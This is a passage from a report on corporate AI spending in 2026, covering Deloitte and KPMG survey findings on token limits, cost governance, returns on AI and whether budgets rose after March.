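Dashboards report spending after it has happened, and only 36% of organisations had a token limit to stop it beforehand. More of them, 61%, reviewed costs before approving a project, but that helps less when nobody knows how heavily staff will use it. Some 41% of leaders said they would consider "token-maxxing", in which companies reward employees for using as many tokens as possible, and 22% were against it. Spending driven by such rewards is weak evidence that a company finds AI useful.

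Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) reports that most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use that exceeded approved limits. Such a delay need not ruin a large company's budget. A plan of $202 million a year allows about $550,000 a day. If the company spent twice that for a week, it would overspend by about $3.9 million, or 2% of the year's plan. A small company with one badly designed agent could overspend by much more relative to its size. For most large companies, months of slightly high bills that nobody notices are probably a greater risk than a single week of heavy overspending.

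By the third quarter, 89% of the leaders in KPMG's worldwide survey reported measurable value from AI, but only 12% consistently compared that value with its cost across the organisation, and another 26% did so for most projects. Among organisations with an established return, 48% made the comparison consistently. KPMG's *Growing adoption signals progress as cost visibility and accountability drive AI value* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the second quarter, when 15% of leaders with a clear view of costs had achieved a return, compared with 3% of the others.

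In the title of that release, KPMG presents the link as cause and effect. Watching costs probably helps, because a company can then drop the projects that lose money. But a company cannot claim an established return until it has measured its costs, so the link exists partly by definition.

### Did spending rise after March?

Total spending by AI buyers almost certainly rose between March and the autumn, because suppliers' revenue grew too fast for any other explanation. Large American companies probably increased their spending too. Their planned spending held steady in the spring, planned spending worldwide rose by about 12% over the summer, and many companies were paying more than they had budgeted. None of these surveys suggests that companies were generally cutting back.

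The capital budgets that KPMG asked about in March are harder to judge. Token bills are mostly running costs, so a company could keep to its capital budget and still overspend badly on AI, or cancel a server purchase and spend the money on subscriptions. The figures also don't separate chief executives who believed in a bubble from those who didn't. The surveys of plans had all closed before AI shares fell in the autumn, so the 2027 budgets will be the first plans made after the drop.
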